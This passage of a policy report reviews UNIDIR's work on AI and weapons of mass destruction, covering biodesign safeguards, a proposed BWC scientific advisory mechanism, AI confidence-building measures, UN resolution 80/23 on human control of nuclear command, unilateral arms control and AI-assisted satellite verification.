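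Otim proposed a common safety framework for AI in biodesign. It would harmonise safety filters, define capabilities that should be off limits, set levels of access according to risk, and establish what developers must do and what auditors should expect. Otim also wanted it to ensure that countries in the Global South could use safeguarded tools. Zakaria made a more modest proposal, in which the advisory mechanism would share its assessments promptly and openly, and States that wanted help could use them to find weaknesses in their national systems.

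UNIDIR records no dispute among the three, and their proposals are compatible but require different levels of agreement. Zakaria's depends on States voluntarily sharing information and asking for help. Otim's would require them to agree on forbidden capabilities and common audit standards, which seems a lot to expect of governments that have not agreed on a verification system for laboratories. A voluntary framework would be easier to adopt, but the developers who most needed it could ignore it.

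The next session, on 5 February 2026, dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The speakers in UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) were Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. They considered how to reduce biological risks without obstructing peaceful research. The approaches under discussion were rules that become stricter as risk rises, oversight that anticipates new capabilities, and international cooperation. UNIDIR's written account does not attribute claims or disagreements to individual speakers, or show which approaches they favoured.

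### A scientific advisory mechanism

The idea of a scientific body for the BWC predates these briefings, and UNIDIR published a study of possible models in June 2021. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, held a trial meeting of such a body in Trieste to discuss AI. Thirty-eight technical experts from 32 countries attended and, according to the Partnership, stressed the need to keep AI under continuous review. The trial showed that an international panel could be assembled and could report on AI, but it could not test whether governments would accept inconvenient conclusions from a permanent panel.

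UNIDIR and the support unit held two meetings on 20 and 21 August 2026, alongside a session of the Working Group. The first was about the design of a permanent mechanism. UNIDIR (2026) reports that the proposed mechanism would combine an open-ended body, in which all members could take part, with a smaller reporting committee. Broad participation would make the results more acceptable to governments, and the committee could do the detailed technical work. Speakers agreed that the mechanism should only advise and should feed its findings into the treaty's existing reviews.

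Speakers also drew on the experience of other scientific bodies. The 25 members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board serve rotating terms and do not represent their governments, which helps protect the board's independence. Speakers also recommended recording dissenting views in final reports. This would suit reports on AI, because experts disagree about how much it helps attackers, and requiring unanimity could make a report too vague to use. The experience of the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board showed that diplomats are more likely to use short, accessible briefs.

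The mechanism was still a proposal when UNIDIR described the meetings in September. If members create it, it could help them reach a common understanding of technical advances sooner. They would still have to agree on how to respond, and the mechanism would have no power to carry out inspections.

### Tools that governments can use already

The second August meeting covered practical tools, several of which do not depend on a new treaty body. The World Health Organization has developed a tool that guides a government or institution through a series of steps, calculates a risk score and identifies gaps in its management of biological risks. RAND's Risk Index Observatory grades AI-enabled biological tools, such as protein-design software, so that governments can focus on the riskiest ones without restricting the whole field. A high grade indicates a hazardous capability, but a particular group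 could turn it into a weapon only if it had everything else it needed.

IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, presented a map of DNA synthesis rules from more than fifty regulatory frameworks and a free system that helps companies screen orders for risky sequences. Screening is useful because it happens just before a digital design becomes physical material, and the company doesn't need to know whether the customer used AI. It protects best if nearly all suppliers take part, since a customer refused by one company can try another. UNIDIR reports that speakers thought such tools could help States meet their duties under Article IV and build confidence in one another, and could inform later work on verification.

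### Chemical weapons and the OPCW

UNIDIR seems to have published much less on AI and chemical weapons than on AI and biology. Puscas deals with both in the same short passage, and the briefing series is about the biological treaty. The chemical and biological network of the Science and Technology Watchtower could produce more, but it has not yet produced a body of research.

The OPCW has less need for an outside institute to draw attention to the subject. It held a global conference on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention in Rabat in October 2024, and its Scientific Advisory Board has since set up a temporary working group on AI. It also has inspectors who could use the results, for instance in deciding which new compounds or production methods deserve attention.

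The experts in the Vienna survey expected AI's effect on chemical weapons to be incremental. They strongly agreed that AI can help predict toxicity and design new agents if it has enough data. But Bajema and Zarka point out that many traditional agents are already effective, which gives an attacker little reason to invent a new one. Anyone who did would still have to obtain large quantities of ingredients and handle a lethal product without being poisoned or caught. AI might be more useful for finding suppliers or evading export controls, so the treaty's enforcers have reason to monitor purchases as closely as new molecules.

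## Risk reduction and verification: what UNIDIR proposes

UNIDIR's proposals start with voluntary steps that need no treaty. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) follows up the 2023 classification of AI risks with ten measures that States might consider. Puscas offers them for discussion and says they do not necessarily reflect UNIDIR's position.

### What States would disclose about their AI

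Confidence-building measures became part of diplomacy during the Cold War. Thirty-five States agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them. Neighbours could compare a notice of troop manoeuvres with what they saw on the ground. AI software gives outsiders much less to observe, so they would have to rely more on what a government chose to tell them.

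Under Puscas's proposals, a State could publish a national AI strategy, describe how it checks that new AI-enabled weapons are lawful, and share lessons from testing. Officers from different armed forces could meet regularly to discuss doctrine and work through scenarios in which autonomous systems might cause escalation. A more demanding measure would be for States to agree not to use AI for certain high-risk purposes. Nuclear command would be an obvious candidate, although Puscas doesn't name it. The list directly mentions weapons of mass destruction only once, where it suggests that experts raise awareness of AI risks in other disarmament forums, such as BWC meetings.

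In late May 2024, UNIDIR presented these ideas to delegates from all the UN's regional groups. The delegates scored each option's political acceptability and expected impact from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The table gives the average scores for eight of the options.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
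| Raise awareness of AI risks in disarmament forums | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Start a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

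Delegates thought an agreement on high-risk uses would achieve the most, but found it less acceptable than writing a national strategy, which commits a government to very little. Military talks scored well on both effectiveness and acceptability. Most of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, and Puscas cautions that a larger group might have answered differently. The expert group came last more clearly, and Puscas suggests that governments feared duplicating existing work and that small delegations lacked the staff for another forum. One participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

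Delegates also raised concerns that the scores don't capture. Some thought a focus on risk could obscure AI's benefits, such as better protection of civilians in war. Others noted that AI has no agreed definition, although the lack of a definition of a space weapon had not prevented confidence-building measures for outer space. Several wanted help for countries with little AI expertise, which might otherwise be unable to take part.

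Experience with the BWC suggests that disclosure alone may not build much confidence. Puscas reports that few members submit their annual forms consistently, partly because they lack trained staff but mainly because they are unwilling. Some forms contain mistakes or conflict with public information, which can create the doubts they are supposed to remove. Reports on military AI could have the same problems, and other States would find them harder to check.

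### The 2025 road map

In July 2025, Persi Paoli and colleagues included a ten-step road map in their submission on military AI. Several of the steps could apply to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, although none mentions them by name.

The first step is a UN process on military AI. States would agree on principles for responsible use, develop them into voluntary norms and adopt confidence-building measures. They might give notice of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, and report accidents and near misses so that others could learn from them. Notice of an air defence exercise could make a sudden launch of interceptors less alarming to a neighbour. Reports of near misses in early warning would be especially valuable, because a false alarm there could lead to nuclear use, but governments would be most reluctant to share these reports, since each could reveal a weakness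 in the systems they guard most closely.

Other proposed steps are domestic. Armed forces would keep detailed logs of decisions about AI systems, give operators a way to override the software, and train them under realistic conditions, including attempts by an adversary to deceive the system. Such training might have helped the Patriot crews whose system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Civilian and military officials would jointly review new technology before deployment to anticipate misuse, and these reviews could be useful for biodesign tools. Strict rules for retiring military AI systems would make it harder for armed groups to obtain them.

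The national steps are more practical because a government can take them without waiting for its rivals. The first step calls for something close to the new bodies that delegates had scored lowest a year earlier. Persi Paoli and colleagues argue that it is needed because existing forums each cover a narrow subject, such as cybersecurity or autonomous weapons, and leave gaps between them. They add that States could adopt general norms and still negotiate binding rules for particular uses.

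### What States have proposed on nuclear risk

Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, collects proposals that States made between the 2015 NPT review conference and a preparatory meeting in 2024. The compendium draws on more than 100 official documents, mainly UN resolutions, NPT working papers and national statements. The proposals belong to the States that made them, and Opatowski does not assess how well they would work. They fall into eight categories:

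- arms control and disarmament, including cuts in stockpiles
- multilateral agreements and commitments, such as the NPT and nuclear-weapon-free zones
- crisis prevention and management, such as hotlines between leaders
- transparency and confidence-building
- doctrinal and declaratory measures, such as promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- operational measures, such as taking weapons off high alert
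- technological governance
- outreach and research

AI appears mainly under technological governance. China called for a comprehensive assessment of emerging technologies and rules on their military use. Pakistan wanted an international framework that could include legally binding agreements. The United States pointed to its 2023 political declaration on military AI. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of States without nuclear weapons, asked the nuclear powers to look for ways to stop AI from adding to nuclear risks, and suggested that emerging technologies might help reduce those risks. The New Agenda Coalition, another group of non-nuclear States, wanted governments to acknowledge that such technologies make nuclear use more likely.

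AI also appears under operational measures. Belgium called for human control over nuclear decisions, as did France, the United Kingdom and the United States in their joint paper. Most of the AI proposals call for more discussion, general rules or an acknowledgement of the danger, but do not specify what a State would have to change in its own systems.

Some older proposals that don't mention AI might reduce its risks more than those that do. Taking weapons off high alert, known as de-alerting, would give leaders more time to discover that an alarm was false, whatever caused it. Many States without nuclear weapons support this, and some want nuclear powers to give up plans to launch on warning of an attack. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT more often mention de-targeting, which means not aiming missiles at particular countries in peacetime. Under a 1994 agreement between Russia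 and the United States, a missile launched by accident would land in the ocean. De-targeting would not help if a leader ordered an attack because of a false alarm, since crews can re-aim the missiles.

States also disagree about the purpose of nuclear risk reduction. Some see it as temporary protection on the way to disarmament. Others, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, worry that it could distract from disarmament or replace it. In November 2026, UNIDIR publicised a webinar, *Putting the disarmament machinery to work for nuclear risk reduction*, on how existing disarmament bodies could turn State proposals into practical steps.

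### Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025, after the period Opatowski covers. Mexico was among the States that proposed it, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The resolution is not legally binding, and UNIDIR did not write it.

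In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems until States have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies that confirm this control and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. They would also report voluntarily on how they implement these policies, as far as national security allows. The Assembly also calls for confidence-building measures in existing forums and puts the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

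This is broader than a promise that a person will make the final decision, since it could also cover the software that informs that person. But the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", so each government decides how much checking is enough.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists the opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed State voted in favour.

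*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes their differing reasons. Russia said that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution neglected risks outside NC3, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed States manage their systems and in what they disclose.

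The Western objection has some basis. The Assembly mentions benefits for disarmament verification and says that AI related to nuclear weapons should contribute to risk reduction, but it does not discuss how AI might improve early warning. However, the demand for human control would not forbid such uses, and the preamble notes that France and Britain have promised such control. Their votes therefore do not show that they have abandoned that promise. They may have wanted to keep other States from setting its terms and asking for evidence of it.

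Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution is valuable mainly because it creates a regular place to discuss the issue. ORF also considers it constructive, but argues that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear States limit what it can achieve. Nuclear-armed States want an advantage over their adversaries, so they keep their progress secret, and others can't easily tell how much AI they use. ORF sees little sign that India will automate nuclear command soon, but still recommends that the country upgrade its NC3 systems and respond with greater agility as other nuclear powers change their positions on AI. If every nuclear-armed State followed similar advice, each would have a reason to move faster.

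### Acting without an agreement

Conditions for negotiation worsened in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and US strategic nuclear forces, expired in February, and that year's NPT review conference ended without consensus. *Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026), a paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says the institutions and treaties for managing nuclear dangers are weakening, but argues that multilateral work on practical measures, such as securing nuclear materials, still matters.

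A State can also act alone. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) study three such cases for UNIDIR: the US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 and the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991. Unilateral steps are quick and flexible, and they can lead to negotiations. But rivals may dismiss them as propaganda or fail to reciprocate, and the State that took them can reverse them.

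Bidgood and Revill suggest that the State explain the step privately to rivals before announcing it, give precise details, and show publicly that it has carried the step out. Rivals are more likely to respond to a step that requires sacrifice and is hard to undo. These points rest on only three cases, all American or Soviet, so they are hypotheses more than established rules.

A nuclear-armed State could apply this advice to AI by publishing the kind of policy resolution 80/23 calls for, without waiting for the others. By Bidgood and Revill's criteria, however, a declaration of human control would be a weak signal, because it would be easy to make and a government could secretly reverse it with a software update. De-alerting some missiles would be a stronger signal because it would reduce the State's military readiness, though rivals would want evidence that it had happened.

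Bidgood and Revill do not expect much reciprocity in the nuclear field while nuclear-armed States are modernising their arsenals and some are expanding them. They see better opportunities on space and biological weapons. In an annex to their study, Christopher Park suggests that States could voluntarily reveal more about biodefence and classified life science research. He suggests this would carry little risk and be more valuable if several countries did it. Rabia Akhtar draws a more limited lesson from India and Pakistan, where unilateral steps may not lead to agreements but can gain time and make behaviour more predictable in a crisis.

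Russia offered to respect New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Dmitry Stefanovich, also writing in the annex, reported in March 2026 that Russia still appeared to be doing so to some extent. Without the treaty's inspections, other governments have to judge whether Russia is complying mainly from their own satellites and intelligence.

### How AI could help with verification

Persi Paoli and colleagues mention monitoring and verification among the opportunities that a small but growing body of research is exploring. In the preamble to resolution 80/23, the Assembly also encourages research on AI for verifying nuclear disarmament. In discussing satellite images, UNIDIR claims that AI could "revolutionize" the search for undeclared nuclear activities.

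Commercial and government satellites take far more pictures than analysts can study closely. An AI model could compare each new image of a site with older ones and flag changes such as fresh tunnelling, a new security fence or unusual traffic. An analyst would then look for an innocent explanation and check other evidence. If doubts remained, inspectors or other governments could ask the State to explain and perhaps request a visit.

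Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts receive 50,000 images a month and five of them show a change that matters. A model catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The analysts would expect:

- Correct flags: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- False flags: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500
- Images to check: about 505, instead of 50,000

Only about one flag in 112 would be correct, but the model would still cut the analysts' work by 99 per cent. In early warning, so many false alarms could be disastrous because leaders may have only minutes to respond. Here an analyst can spend days on a suspicious image, and a false alarm usually only wastes time. Missed changes are a greater concern. With these numbers the model would overlook one about every two months, and analysts who relied on it might never look at that image.

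Such misses are more likely because the world has few uranium enrichment plants or missile bases for a model to learn from, and still fewer secret ones. A State hiding a facility would also try to make it look different from the known examples. Training a model on simulated images risks teaching it errors, just as training on simulated missile attacks does.

The difficulty of explaining a model's output matters less if people use the output only to decide where to look. A government could not reasonably accuse another of cheating because a model had produced a high score, but an analyst could point to a new tunnel entrance in an image and let others judge. An accusation should therefore rest on evidence that people can assess without the model. This is harder if the model detects a pattern across thousands of images that is too faint for any person to see.

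States may also disagree about whose model to trust. Russia might reject findings from a model trained by an American company, and the United States might reject findings from a Russian one. They could build a model together from shared images, but a State planning to cheat could then test its camouflage against the model until it was no longer flagged. If they kept the model secret to prevent this, they would have less reason to trust it. Each side might do better to run its own model and share only the images and analysis behind a complaint.

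The Federation of American Scientists published a more ambitious plan in 2025, *Inspections Without Inspectors*. It would replace some on-site inspections with satellites and other remote sensors, and AI would help to process the data. The State under inspection would cooperate to make the images easier to interpret, for example by opening a missile silo as a satellite passed overhead. This could suit rivals that refuse to admit each other's inspectors. But satellites can't see inside a closed building or count the warheads inside a missile, so the plan would work better for limits on launchers than on warheads.

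### Inspections and voluntary proof

UNIDIR has also worked on verification methods that do not depend on AI. In March 2023, it and several partners tested on-site inspection procedures for confirming that a site contains no nuclear weapons, using a former missile base in Menzingen, Switzerland. Confirming that weapons are absent is easier than confirming that an object is a real warhead, because measuring a warhead could reveal secrets about its design. Inspectors can use radiation detectors to check that an object is not a nuclear weapon without learning anything sensitive.

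The method could support an agreement to remove warheads from certain bases. Satellites, with or without AI, could monitor vehicles arriving or leaving, and inspectors could look inside the buildings. The exercise tested procedures and instruments, not AI. Like other field exercises, it depended on a cooperative host.

A State could also provide evidence when no treaty requires it. Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig call this demonstrative verification in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 UNIDIR study that Bidgood and Revill cite. For example, a government that said it had emptied a storage site could open it to visitors or leave it visible to satellites. This would address the usual lack of agreed monitoring, one of the main weaknesses of unilateral steps. But the State would choose what to show, so it could prove that one site was empty without proving that it had not moved the weapons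 elsewhere. AI could help others search for those weapons, but demonstrative verification does not depend on AI.

None of these methods would do much to verify a promise about AI itself. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but not the software in a command centre. To check the software, inspectors would need access to some of a State's most secret systems, and the State could change it after they left. A State could more easily show that people would have time to exercise control, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles and letting inspectors confirm that none were at the launch sites.
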